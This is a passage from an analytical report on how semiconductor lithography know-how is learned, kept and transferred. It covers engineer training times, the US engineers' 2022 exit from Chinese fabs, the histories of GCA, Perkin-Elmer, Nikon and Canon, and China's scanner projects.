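| Applied Materials, new field service engineers | Until they are proficient | 190 days | Measured from repair records, from Training magazine |
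| ASML, EUV engineers | From novice to working independently | 18 months | Company estimate by ASML |

Only Applied Materials' figure of 190 days, for the 2024 financial year, is a measurement. The company used to have local mentors rate each engineer from 0 to 3 on hundreds of tasks, but it now calculates a score from repair records, using speed, accuracy and repetition. When it compared the two methods for more than 800 engineers, the average scores were 2.03 and 1.99, though averages can match even when many individual scores don't. The new score also compares engineers with others in the same job grade, so a new hire rated proficient may be good for a beginner but not yet ready for difficult faults. That lower standard and the unusual complexity of EUV scanners probably explain part of the difference from ASML's 18 months.

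An ASML engineer who is ready for simple maintenance after three to six months of training needs another 12 to 15 months before she can work independently on an EUV machine. Even if she spent all of that time learning things that nobody had written down, the unwritten part of the job would take little more than a year to learn, given a working machine and colleagues to ask. Mastering the job takes longer, though. Lam Research asks applicants for a senior service post to have at least 12 years' experience with a bachelor's degree, or eight with a master's. All these figures are for people who service machines or tune processes on them, and learning to design a scanner presumably takes much longer.

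### Practice machines, simulators and sign-offs

ASML's centre in Taiwan lets trainees practise on working modules from EUV machines. Its newer centre in Phoenix began training engineers in 2024 and expects to teach more than 1,000 a year, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *ASML Unveils Technical Academy In Phoenix* (2025). ASML decided that a complete High NA machine would cost too much to keep for training, so it planned to use simplified hardware, virtual reality, software and theory classes.

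The High NA curriculum covers 350 service actions in nine weeks. These are jobs such as replacing a component and getting the machine running again. There is less to learn than that number suggests, because many of the jobs share steps. Muijters compares them with car repairs, many of which involve opening the bonnet and lifting the vehicle. Shared steps make up about 75% of the training. The theory class that Muijters watched spent most of its time comparing High NA with the previous EUV model, so the trainees probably knew that model already. Nine weeks is therefore closer to the time an experienced engineer needs for courses on a new generation than to the time a beginner needs.

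Applied Materials uses simulators that reproduce a tool's control screens, including its warnings and faults. The company says a simulator costs 1,000 to 10,000 times less to run than a live tool, and that students move on to the real controls without further lessons. But a simulated screen can't teach anyone how a properly seated part feels. Virtual reality is of limited help with this because fine hand movements are hard to simulate. ASML uses augmented reality, which adds instructions to the engineer's view of the real machine, for training and maintenance.

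When the pandemic stopped travel, Applied Materials taught theory by video. Each student then completed a list of practical tasks near home, and a qualified expert had to sign off on each task. KLA also moved months of its teaching online but still brings new engineers to a cleanroom to work on its tools. Both companies evidently think people can learn theory remotely but need real equipment to learn the physical work.

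Applied Materials certifies its field engineers at five levels. Engineers do frequent, simple maintenance at the first level, take on common repairs at the third and infrequent problems at the fourth, and specialise in particular technologies or products at the fifth. The company certifies assemblers in individual skills. Its software reads the assembly instructions, picks out steps that need a critical skill, and lists colleagues qualified to teach it. New employees can't do those steps until somebody has signed them off. The company also runs an apprenticeship for technicians and assemblers in Texas.

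The company reports several gains from these methods:

- Time to proficiency for new service engineers fell from 200 days to 190 after it introduced the automated scores.
- More than 900 engineers took a redesigned course that combined short videos, simulations and group sessions. Their average labour hours then fell by more than 20%, and the median by more than 50%.
- In the first year of the assembly software, reports of faulty material fell by more than 9% and the cost of scrap by more than 30%.

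These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. If the median labour figure fell much further than the average, the training probably shortened ordinary jobs more than the longest ones, where unwritten knowledge presumably matters most.

### What fills the months

Muijters interviewed ten ASML engineers who had recently finished EUV training, along with two trainers and two knowledge managers. The engineers rated their confidence at an average of 72% for the training period but only 56% for later field work. One interviewee explained that confidence drops when engineers can't use a new skill immediately. Nobody knows when a particular repair will next be needed, and by then an engineer may have half forgotten how to do it.

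Trainees therefore spend some of the 18 months waiting for faults to occur, which is consistent with the view that machine time sets the pace. They also wait for equipment and for people. In the hands-on classes that Muijters observed, about six engineers shared the practice time. ASML finds it hard to teach more on the job because experienced engineers are busy with complex problems, customers object that their fabs are not training facilities, and mistakes on such expensive machines cost too much. An engineer may know how to do a repair for months before anyone lets her do it alone.

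An AI system could skip some of this. It could read the instructions for all 350 service actions in minutes and would not forget any of them after a year. ASML would have to train it only once, whereas the company expects to train more than 1,000 people a year in Phoenix alone. But a fab that won't let a trainee practise on its scanner might be at least as cautious about an AI system, so the wait for permission could remain.

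Training times also leave out what recruits learned before they were hired. A new engineer arrives with a technical education and more than twenty years' practice using her hands. AI systems already have plenty of technical knowledge, but a robot would need to acquire the manual skill. Having an AI system direct an untrained person might avoid the need for such a robot, although AI help in the biology trial did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks.

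Engineers also have more to learn because old machines stay in use. KLA has about 50,000 tools installed, more than half of them over 18 years old, and it trains engineers on both old and new models. Knowledge of a model can therefore remain useful for decades after its successor ships. An AI system that took as long as a person to learn an inspection tool could still use that knowledge for many years.

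### American engineers leave Chinese fabs

In October 2022 new US export rules removed experienced service engineers from some of China's most advanced fabs by barring Americans and American companies from servicing equipment there without a licence. Within about a week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began pulling employees out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reports that the companies were withdrawing dozens of support staff and had paused upgrades to their tools. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Congress that the rules ended remote help as well as visits (McGuire, 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*).

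In 2021, Lam supplied 46% of YMTC's etching equipment and Applied Materials another 11%, according to *Tech War or Phony War* (Fuller, 2023). If those machines had depended on their makers' engineers from week to week, production should have suffered badly without them.

Yet YMTC kept operating, and nearly two years later TechNode (2024) described it as making 232-layer memory chips and giving more of the work to Chinese tools, while still relying on key machines from Lam and ASML. Its growth faltered in the second half of 2023. 3DTested, citing the research firm TechInsights, attributes this mainly to a shortage of new etching and deposition tools, and says the suppliers' withdrawal made matters worse.

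Spare parts were hard to get because Lam had stopped supplying equipment and services. Its machines need regular replacements for parts such as electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. The South China Morning Post reported that YMTC asked Chinese toolmakers to develop substitutes. Chinese fabs with older ASML scanners get round the controls by buying parts on secondary markets, including some taken from dismantled machines, according to Tom's Hardware. They hire independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, to install and calibrate the parts.

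The episode is good evidence that a fab with skilled engineers can keep complicated machines working for at least a couple of years after the toolmaker's staff leave. It is weaker evidence about how the engineers learned to do so, because YMTC's engineers had probably worked beside Lam's staff and could have picked up much of their knowledge before October 2022. Continued production also doesn't show that the machines ran well. Breakdown and yield figures from before and after the withdrawal would help show how well they ran, but chipmakers seldom publish them.

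The cut-off was also incomplete. The Netherlands and Japan, where the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron are based, largely did not restrict servicing, and McGuire says allied companies kept staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs. Fuller found that the United States granted equipment licences very loosely in the first year, and that Chinese companies bought heavily from Applied Materials and Lam in the third quarter of 2023.

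### The proposed ban on servicing

McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML, and recommends that the US Commerce Department restrict allied companies from servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs. YMTC's experience with Lam's machines is a reason to doubt that the scanners would stop quickly, although a scanner may be harder to maintain than an etch tool. Elsewhere in his testimony, McGuire predicts more modestly that a ban would degrade China's advanced production. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, also recommends restricting service on the immersion DUV machines that China already has.

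The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to adopt controls equivalent to America's and, if they refused, extend American controls to their companies' machines. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The bill's ban on servicing would cover repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. TrendForce reports that a revised version dropped a China-wide ban on one kind of etching equipment but kept the controls on immersion DUV.

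ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales (IO+, 2026, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected to American rules that reach beyond American territory, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026.

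If it passed, it would test what fabs can do alone more severely than the 2022 withdrawal did, because ASML's engineers would have to leave too. If scanners drifted out of alignment within weeks, while parts were still plentiful, that would suggest the fabs had depended on knowledge in the engineers' heads. A slow decline as particular parts ran out would suggest that the fabs had depended on supplies instead. Software updates would complicate the comparison, since they contain knowledge that ASML's staff have put into code.

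Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korean companies with memory chip plants in China, worry that future rules could stop the repair of Western tools there. WDEZ reports that they are keeping Chinese toolmakers in reserve to maintain and upgrade their existing production lines. The chipmakers seem to expect that engineers who build similar machines could learn to maintain American ones, at least well enough to keep a fab open.

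## What was lost when lithography makers declined or left the market

When American engineers left China's fabs in 2022, their employers still had their knowledge. A toolmaker's closure is a harder test of whether know-how exists only in a team that works together. If it does, it should disappear when the team breaks up, leaving anyone who wants it later to work it out again.

Most of the companies that led the lithography business before 1995 later shrank or left, so there are several cases to study. They are hard to interpret because a company can fail after losing its know-how, but it can also run out of money or sell unreliable machines while its engineers know as much as ever. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what went wrong before the team broke up.

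### GCA and the first steppers

In the early 1970s chipmakers printed patterns with aligners, which transferred a full-size pattern to the whole wafer. GCA, a Massachusetts company, replaced them with the stepper, which shrinks the pattern, exposes one small area, moves the wafer and repeats. According to Chip History's *GCA*, the company derived its first stepper from a machine for making masks. The stepper could print details of one micrometre, about five times finer than the best aligners could, and it lined up the layers better. Chuma (2005), in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, dates the launch to 1976 and says GCA then had almost the whole stepper market.

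Nikon took about three years to produce a rival, starting work in 1977 and selling its first stepper in 1980. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, an MIT thesis (Pieczulewski, 1995), explains that Nikon had been grinding high-resolution lenses for microscopes since 1925 and made very precise controls for telescopes. Five Japanese electronics companies in a joint, government-backed research project then paid Nikon to deliver a prototype. Nikon took no part in the project's discussions and got none of its research results, but it received a demanding specification, which was useful because it showed what five large customers wanted.

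A company with the right related skills, such as Nikon, could build a competitive stepper without GCA's engineers to teach it. This counts against the view that toolmaking knowledge passes only between people who work together, although Nikon had spent fifty years acquiring those skills.

Pieczulewski gives each company's share of the whole lithography market, aligners included:

| Company | 1982 | 1989 |
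| --- | --- | --- |
| Perkin-Elmer (listed for 1989 under its later owner, Silicon Valley Group) | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Canon | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Nikon | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| GCA | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| ASML (founded in 1984) | – | 8.8% |

The market nearly tripled between those years, from $415 million to $1.2 billion. On these figures GCA's sales more than doubled, though the 1989 number may include steppers made by its new owner. GCA lost its lead because Nikon grew much faster. If GCA had forgotten how to build its product, its sales would probably have fallen.

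A former GCA executive quoted by Pieczulewski recalled that by 1980 Japanese chipmakers found the company's stepper unreliable, slow and hard to operate. GCA knew this but thought a machine good enough for American customers should be good enough for Japanese ones. SemiWiki quotes a customer who bought Japanese steppers because they were "the best available".

*The Fab visualizations*, an online history with no named author, says that senior technicians tuned GCA's steppers by hand and that Nikon's steppers ran longer between failures. If that is right, GCA's reliance on unwritten skill was part of its problem. GCA had few senior technicians to send to Japan, so steppers that needed one to get them working were hard to support there.

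GCA may also have had less chance to learn from its machines than Nikon did. *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, describes interviews with executives at 31 American suppliers, including GCA. Executives at 21 of them said chipmakers did not share technical data on how the suppliers' equipment performed. Three said their Japanese customers gave better feedback.

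SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip and computer companies formed in 1987, tried to fix this. Congress gave it $100 million a year, and its members matched it. Its most expensive project was to improve GCA's stepper. SEMATECH bought 14 of the machines and put them in the fabs of four member companies, so that GCA would get data from several production lines.

By then GCA belonged to General Signal, a conglomerate that already had a stepper business. General Signal had rescued GCA in 1988 for $70 million to $80 million, including its debts, according to Tech Monitor. In 1992 General Signal decided to sell GCA, which had lost about $7 million in nine months. Tech Monitor reported that General Signal expected the sale to cost it $58.2 million after tax. No one rescued GCA this time, and General Signal closed it in May 1993, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, another online history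 without a named author.

In 1989 ASML had almost the same market share as GCA. Chuma thinks GCA left the market partly because it depended on outside suppliers, especially Zeiss, for its lenses, but ASML depended on Zeiss too. ASML also lost money constantly in its early years, and one of its two founding shareholders could not afford to stay in. The other, Philips, raised its stake and kept the company going. It is hard to know how GCA would have done with an owner like that, but the comparison suggests that a patient owner mattered at least as much as any difference in what the engineers knew.

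There seems to be no good public record of where GCA's engineers went. At least one specialised part of GCA's know-how outlived the company in its lens unit, Tropel, which stayed in business. *FAB / VOL. II* says Corning bought Tropel in 2001. By then, SEMATECH was using a Tropel lens in an experimental machine that printed lines as narrow as 50 nanometres (*International Sematech to Upgrade Microstepper*).

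When GCA closed in 1993, Nikon, Canon and ASML were all selling steppers, so nobody had to relearn how to build one. Outsiders therefore had little reason to try to recover GCA's methods from its files, and the closure can't show whether they could have done so.

### What executives blamed

GAO asked the 31 suppliers' executives to give each of eight possible causes of their industry's decline a score out of ten. The high cost of capital scored highest at 7.9, followed by poor relations with chipmakers at 7.4. The executives were talking to government auditors about an aid programme, so they had an obvious reason to stress the cost of capital. Loss of skilled staff was not among the eight causes, so the scores do not show how important the executives thought it was.

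The following year, USITC, the US government's trade commission, asked American and Japanese equipment suppliers to rate 23 factors in their competitiveness, including turnover of skilled labour. The Americans put price and performance first and turnover joint 16th, while the Japanese put turnover 11th. This is the most direct evidence that losing people was not the main problem. However, the survey covered the whole equipment industry rather than lithography alone, and managers may not notice what a departing engineer knew until a machine goes wrong.

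Both groups of suppliers ranked protection of intellectual property 18th. According to USITC, toolmakers often chose not to patent inventions because the application would show competitors how to design around them, and because complicated machines were relatively hard to reverse-engineer. Even so, some European toolmakers refused to sell to a Japanese company that wanted only one machine, because they suspected it planned to pass the machine to a local toolmaker.

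### Perkin-Elmer's machines under new owners

Perkin-Elmer, another American company, introduced an aligner in 1973 that projected the pattern onto the wafer instead of holding the mask against or just above it. In 1982 Perkin-Elmer was the world's largest lithography company. Steppers then took much of its market, and a reported $100 million of investment did not win back the lead.

In May 1990 Perkin-Elmer sold two-thirds of its lithography business to Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which had earlier tried to buy GCA. IBM promised to fund development and buy machines, and SEMATECH also contributed. Without IBM, Perkin-Elmer might have closed the business.

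SVG kept the know-how in use. Its Micrascan machine combined the aligner with the stepper. Light passed through a narrow slit and swept across one section of the wafer, and the machine then moved to the next. Chuma explains that such a machine has the advantage of using only the best part of the lens. ASML, Nikon and Canon all adopted the method, and today's scanners still use it. Silicon Valley Group's *Form 10-K* (1999), the company's annual report to American regulators, describes SVG as the pioneer of the technique. Nine years after the sale, the company was still designing and making its own lenses, mirrors and coatings, and servicing Perkin-Elmer's old type of aligner around the world.

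SVG knew how to build the machines but did not attract enough customers. In the 1999 financial year, Intel accounted for 78% of its lithography sales. The company had not broken into the market in Japan or the rest of East Asia. Several customers had together paid $20 million towards a machine using 193-nanometre light, but some of them withdrew in June 1999, after three competitors had announced or shipped machines of their own. SVG warned investors that chipmakers might not want to rely on so small a supplier for such an important machine.

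ASML bought SVG in 2001, and some of the know-how moved again along with the people and the buildings. The purchase included what became ASML's optics plant in Connecticut and Tinsley, an optics company in California. Chuma lists Tinsley under its new name, ASML Optics, as a polisher of ASML's projection lenses. It is less clear how much of the Micrascan ASML used, since it already sold its own scanners.

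Perkin-Elmer's know-how therefore survived two changes of owner and the loss of most of its market. This is good evidence that a shrinking team can preserve its knowledge as long as someone keeps paying it to build machines. Neither buyer tried to transfer the knowledge without the team, so the case provides little evidence about whether that could have worked.

Some of the know-how lost its value while people still had it, because the industry abandoned the technology it was for. In 1999 Intel agreed to make advance payments for SVG machines that would use 157-nanometre light, and separately invested about $15 million in the company. Tropel's lens for SEMATECH was designed for the same wavelength, and ASML had a prototype running by 2004. The industry then gave up on 157 nanometres. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*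 (Sreenivasan, 2017) lists it as an abandoned method, along with X-rays, projected electrons and projected ions. An AI system that had learned everything these teams knew about 157-nanometre lenses would have had little use for much of it.

### Why Nikon and Canon fell behind

Nikon and Canon together held 70% to 75% of the market until about 1995. ASML's share then rose from 14% in 1995 to about 30% in 2000 and more than half in 2002, according to Chuma.

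Their teams stayed together, and their skills do not seem to have declined. Chuma thought Nikon still had superior component technology. Nikon had sued ASML over seven patents on such things as controlling the scan and isolating the stage from vibration. ASML had already overtaken Nikon by September 2004, when it and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon $147 million in licence fees.

An earlier case shows how an intact team can be misled by what it knows. Rebecca Henderson of MIT described it in an article for Dataquest's *1991 SEMMS Newsletters and Bulletins*. In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half of all contact aligners, which pressed the mask against the wafer. That year it introduced the first aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. The new machine set the gap with a lightly modified version of Kasper's old mechanism. Customers complained that the patterns did not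 line up. Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, because those had usually been the cause with contact aligners.

Canon then brought out an aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper examined it, judged it by the standards they used for their own machines, and called it a copy. They missed the improvement because they did not think the gap mechanism mattered. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

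Henderson argues that established companies' knowledge of how parts affect one another becomes part of their habits, such as who talks to whom and which explanation people try first. The knowledge becomes tacit, and nobody notices when a new design makes it wrong. An AI system trained on a toolmaker's service records could learn the same outdated assumptions. If it had been trained on Kasper's records, for example, it would probably have blamed the customers, as Kasper did.

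Nikon and Canon may have declined partly for a simpler reason, which is that their best customers, Japanese chipmakers, were themselves losing ground. Chuma tested this with yearly figures for 1986 to 2003, relating each company's market share to world chip sales, earlier changes in Japan's share of those sales, and whether DUV machines had overtaken older kinds in shipments. Nikon's share tended to fall after Japanese chipmakers lost ground, but it also fell as world chip sales grew and after DUV machines took over, so weak customers were only part of the cause. The test can't identify what else went wrong in the late 1990s, because it has only 18 years of data and its DUV variable only separates the years before 1998 from those after.

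Chuma's own answer concerns the design of the machines. A perfectly modular machine works as soon as it is assembled from parts that meet their specifications. ASML's scanners were not perfectly modular, and in 2000 each one needed 20 to 30 days of adjustment to the customer's requirements after assembly, then 20 to 30 days of testing in the fab. Nikon's needed 40 to 60 days of adjustment and 30 to 50 days of testing.

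Even so, Chuma argues, a rough division into modules helps during development, when nobody yet knows what the final design will be. It gives specialists from different companies a shared picture of the machine, so they can see where a problem might come from and whom to ask. Chuma calls this benefit "interim modularity". ASML, for example, mapped the control software for its Twinscan machines in a standard diagram language, showing how the modules depended on one another. Chuma found no sign that Nikon or Canon did the same.

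Henderson's article seems to suggest the opposite, since one of the failed companies she studied had organised its engineers by component. The two accounts are consistent if what matters is whether people can see how the components interact. Few engineers at that company were responsible for those interactions.

ASML also put its prototypes at IMEC, a Belgian research institute, where outsiders could use them. A project on 193-nanometre lithography that began there in 1999 brought together seven researchers from ASML, 17 from five resist makers, 13 from five chipmakers and five others. Resist makers could test new resists on ASML's machine before it was on sale, and ASML could learn how the machine behaved with many resists. Nikon and Canon, which made most of their main components themselves, had no comparable place to work.

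Conference papers show the same difference. From the mid-1990s, ASML and its close partners increasingly wrote theirs with chipmakers and other toolmakers, while Nikon wrote most of its papers alone. Nikon was not entirely to blame, because until shortly before Chuma's study, Japanese chipmakers kept their newest processes secret from toolmakers.

All this is good evidence that ASML worked with more outsiders than its rivals did, but weaker evidence that modular design was the reason. ASML bought most of its main components from other companies, so it had to work with them anyway, and it benefited from rising sales to Taiwan's chipmakers. Chuma also points out that if Philips and Zeiss are counted as part of ASML, its formal organisation was almost the same as Nikon's and Canon's.

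But Chuma's study undermines the idea that toolmaking knowledge has to stay inside one close-knit company. Nikon and Canon were closer to that model than ASML was, and they lost. ASML's specialists still met often and exchanged staff with IMEC, so the evidence doesn't show that shared diagrams could have replaced contact between people.

Both Japanese companies later built experimental EUV machines, but neither brought one to market. As late as 2017, Sreenivasan wrote that acceptable speed at a reasonable cost "has remained elusive" for EUV. Sreenivasan was working on a competing technology, but ASML's long struggle with its light source supports the claim. A company with a shrinking market share had good financial reasons to stop, regardless of its engineers' abilities. We don't know whether the two companies' EUV knowledge has survived, and would find out only if one of them resumed EUV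 development.

### Canon buys a team

Canon acquired another kind of lithography, called nanoimprint, by buying Molecular Imprints' semiconductor business in 2014. Nanoimprint machines press a template into liquid resist, harden the resist with ultraviolet light and pull the template away, rather than projecting a pattern with light. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin conceived the version that Canon uses, and their spinout, Molecular Imprints, developed it for chipmaking. Canon kept the business in Austin, and in 2017 Sreenivasan was still working for both the university and Canon's Austin unit.

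One researcher's job can't show how many colleagues stayed. But Canon had been making lithography machines for over forty years, so it was probably better placed than any other company to move the technology to Japan using patents and drawings alone. It kept a unit in Austin instead, which suggests that it valued the people as well as the documents.

The process leaves little room for error. To print 20 wafers an hour, the machine has about a second and a half for each of roughly 100 areas on a wafer to place the droplets of resist, lower the template without trapping air bubbles, align it with the layer beneath to within a few nanometres, harden the resist, and separate the template from the resist without tearing the printed features. The template must be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas a scanner's reticle is four times larger, so flaws in the template matter more.

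The team has already put some of what it knows into software. A program calculates where to place the 10,000 to 100,000 droplets each area needs, accounting for the pattern, evaporation and differences between inkjets. A competitor with a copy of the program could place the droplets well without understanding how the team arrived at its rules. But if a new resist spread differently, the competitor would probably need someone who did understand.

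## What China's lithography projects show about copying a machine

Canon acquired nanoimprint technology by buying the company that developed it, but nobody in China can buy ASML, and ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer there. Chinese companies and institutes have instead designed their own scanners, hired former ASML employees, bought second-hand parts and taken apart old machines.

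Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from anonymous sources or from the organisations themselves. Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin explain in CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that Chinese companies, universities and local governments compete for money and recognition by announcing breakthroughs, so they have reason to exaggerate. A machine that processes wafers in a fab every day is much better evidence than an announcement.

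### SMEE and the fabs that would not use its machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build a Chinese DUV scanner. DUV scanners use a krypton fluoride (KrF) or argon fluoride (ArF) laser. ArF light prints finer patterns, and immersion machines pass it through water. Older machines, called i-line, use a mercury lamp. Under a state research programme, SMEE was to produce an ArF scanner without water, but it fell well short, and in 2008 the government began again with a new programme.

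| SMEE machine | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| i-line | SMEE's only sustained seller, with about 4% of the world market for i-line machines |
| KrF | Brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s, then discontinued because few customers wanted it |
| SSA600 (ArF, without water) | Prototype in 2011, with few sales or none since |
| SSA800 (ArF immersion) | A shareholder announced its success online in 2023 and soon deleted the post; no fab is known to use it |

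The AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of SMEE's SSA600, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that it was in mass production by May 2025. A December 2025 government contract is probably a better guide to what SMEE can reliably make. SMEE agreed to supply a KrF scanner that aligns a chip's layers to within 15 nanometres, for about $16 million. ASML's best immersion machines align them to within 2.5 nanometres.

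SMEE's customers have mostly used its machines for packaging, which comes after a fab has finished the wafer and allows much coarser patterns. The company has not broken into front-end production, where fabs make the transistors. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the country's home-grown scanners, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs".

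The fabs' reluctance to use SMEE's scanners made sense, because a fab that could buy an ASML scanner would get more working chips per wafer and more wafers per hour from it. But this left SMEE with almost no machines running production wafers, so it had little chance of discovering the faults that appear only in use.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A government-run project in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. In December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. ASML's most advanced EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team tried and failed to match that size, then made its machine many times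 larger to get more power, so that it filled nearly a whole factory floor.

The project's recruits include Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans' intimate knowledge. A national recruitment drive for semiconductor experts that began in 2019 offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. The veterans work under false names. One was surprised to receive a false identification card with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

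This supports the view that toolmaking knowledge passes between people, but there was no comparison team with the same parts but without ASML veterans. "Intimate knowledge" can also include both tacit skill and facts that are easy to write down. A retired engineer may have a feel for when a module is properly aligned, but may also remember a gas pressure that ASML keeps secret.

Lin Nan, a well-known recruit from ASML, seems to have brought more than memories of its design. Lin worked at ASML Research from October 2015 and moved to the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics in April 2021, according to Asia Times. Lin's team there filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. According to Tom's Hardware, the team's source uses a solid-state laser, whereas ASML's uses Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser, and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Cymer and ASML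 had reached 2.5% in 2013, and a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Remembering ASML's settings would have been of limited use with a different laser.

Other workers, about 100 recent graduates, learn by taking apart components from EUV and DUV machines and trying to put them back together. A camera above each desk films the work, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. Reuters' sources called this work key to China's lithography efforts.

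Someone who reassembles a component can learn the order in which the pieces go together and how they feel when they fit, much of which ASML's own drawings may leave out. The films also record the failed attempts, which a later trainee or an AI system could learn from. There is no public report of anyone training an AI system on the films.

But the graduates start with parts that someone else has already made correctly. Filming someone refitting a lens doesn't show how Zeiss polished it. Measuring one sample also doesn't show how much each dimension may vary.

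The project gets parts by salvaging older ASML machines and by buying from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optical systems like Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of work.

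Secrecy may slow the project further. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams isolated and unaware of each other's work. ASML's engineers struggled to explain the collector failures of 2018 even though they could talk to each other every day. A Huawei engineer with a similar problem might not know that a colleague could solve it.

The project resembles the Soviet atomic bomb programme more than the Manhattan Project, to which Reuters' sources compared it, because the Soviet programme also began with knowledge of a design that worked. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the Chinese "aren't starting from zero" because commercial EUV now exists.

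### Stolen files and hired engineers

ASML has also lost knowledge that was already written down. Former employees of one of its subsidiaries set up XTAL, a California company, to compete in software that chipmakers use to design reticles. ASML accused them of stealing trade secrets, including source code, and won an $845 million judgment in 2019. According to court documents cited by Reuters, XTAL filed for bankruptcy but continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support.

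Source code is fully codified knowledge, because a copy of a program runs exactly as the original does. Somebody working from a scanner's drawings still has to make the parts, assemble them and find out why the machine doesn't work. Even in the XTAL case, the people accused of taking the code had worked in the business, so their knowledge moved with the files.

The large signing bonuses in Shenzhen suggest that the project's leaders did not think files alone would be enough, but they may instead have offered the bonuses because they could not get the files. Chinese hackers have attacked ASML and related institutions several times, but ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV information. Nobody outside the project knows how much of ASML's documentation it has.

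### Immersion machines reach the fabs

The work on immersion DUV has gone further. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in September 2025 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company founded in 2022. Most of the scanner's parts were Chinese and some were foreign. Yuliangsheng came out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. The Financial Times has reported close ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation.

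The machine can make 28-nanometre chips with one exposure per layer. (The numbers are names for generations of chips, and smaller means more advanced.) A fab could also use it to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing a layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. The Financial Times compared the machine with the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008 or 2009.

In July 2026, a source told Reuters that China had begun mass-producing immersion scanners. The manufacturer, according to Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company set up in 2023 with about $1 billion of registered capital. It had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so China, like Canon, combined know-how by moving people.

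"Mass production" here means about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, compared with the 130 or so immersion machines ASML deploys in a typical year. Aishengna had delivered its first five by 30 July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Potkin's source expected them to need further testing and said they remained far from matching ASML's. Nobody has published their speed, their accuracy or the share of working chips they produce. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is different from making machines that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

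In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (report summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). If the lenses came from second-hand ASML scanners, the number of such scanners on the market would limit how many machines Yuliangsheng could build.

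Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, which covers the same report, gives Yuliangsheng's target as twelve DUV machines by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Aishengna's five. The two figures may include some of the same machines, since the companies share staff and an address, or Yuliangsheng's may include simpler models.

### A 15-watt light source

On 9 October 2026, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* reported that Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography. A week later, the press covered an EUV light source from Langdao Silex, a company set up in 2024 by a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. Langdao says the source produces over 15 watts and that 90% of its components are Chinese. The company expects commercialisation to take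 three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

Fifteen watts is slightly more than ASML's sources delivered at customers' sites in October 2012. Its production sources now deliver about 600 watts, and in February 2026 it announced a 1,000-watt source, according to IO+'s *ASML’s major chipmaking breakthrough boosts output 50%* (2026).

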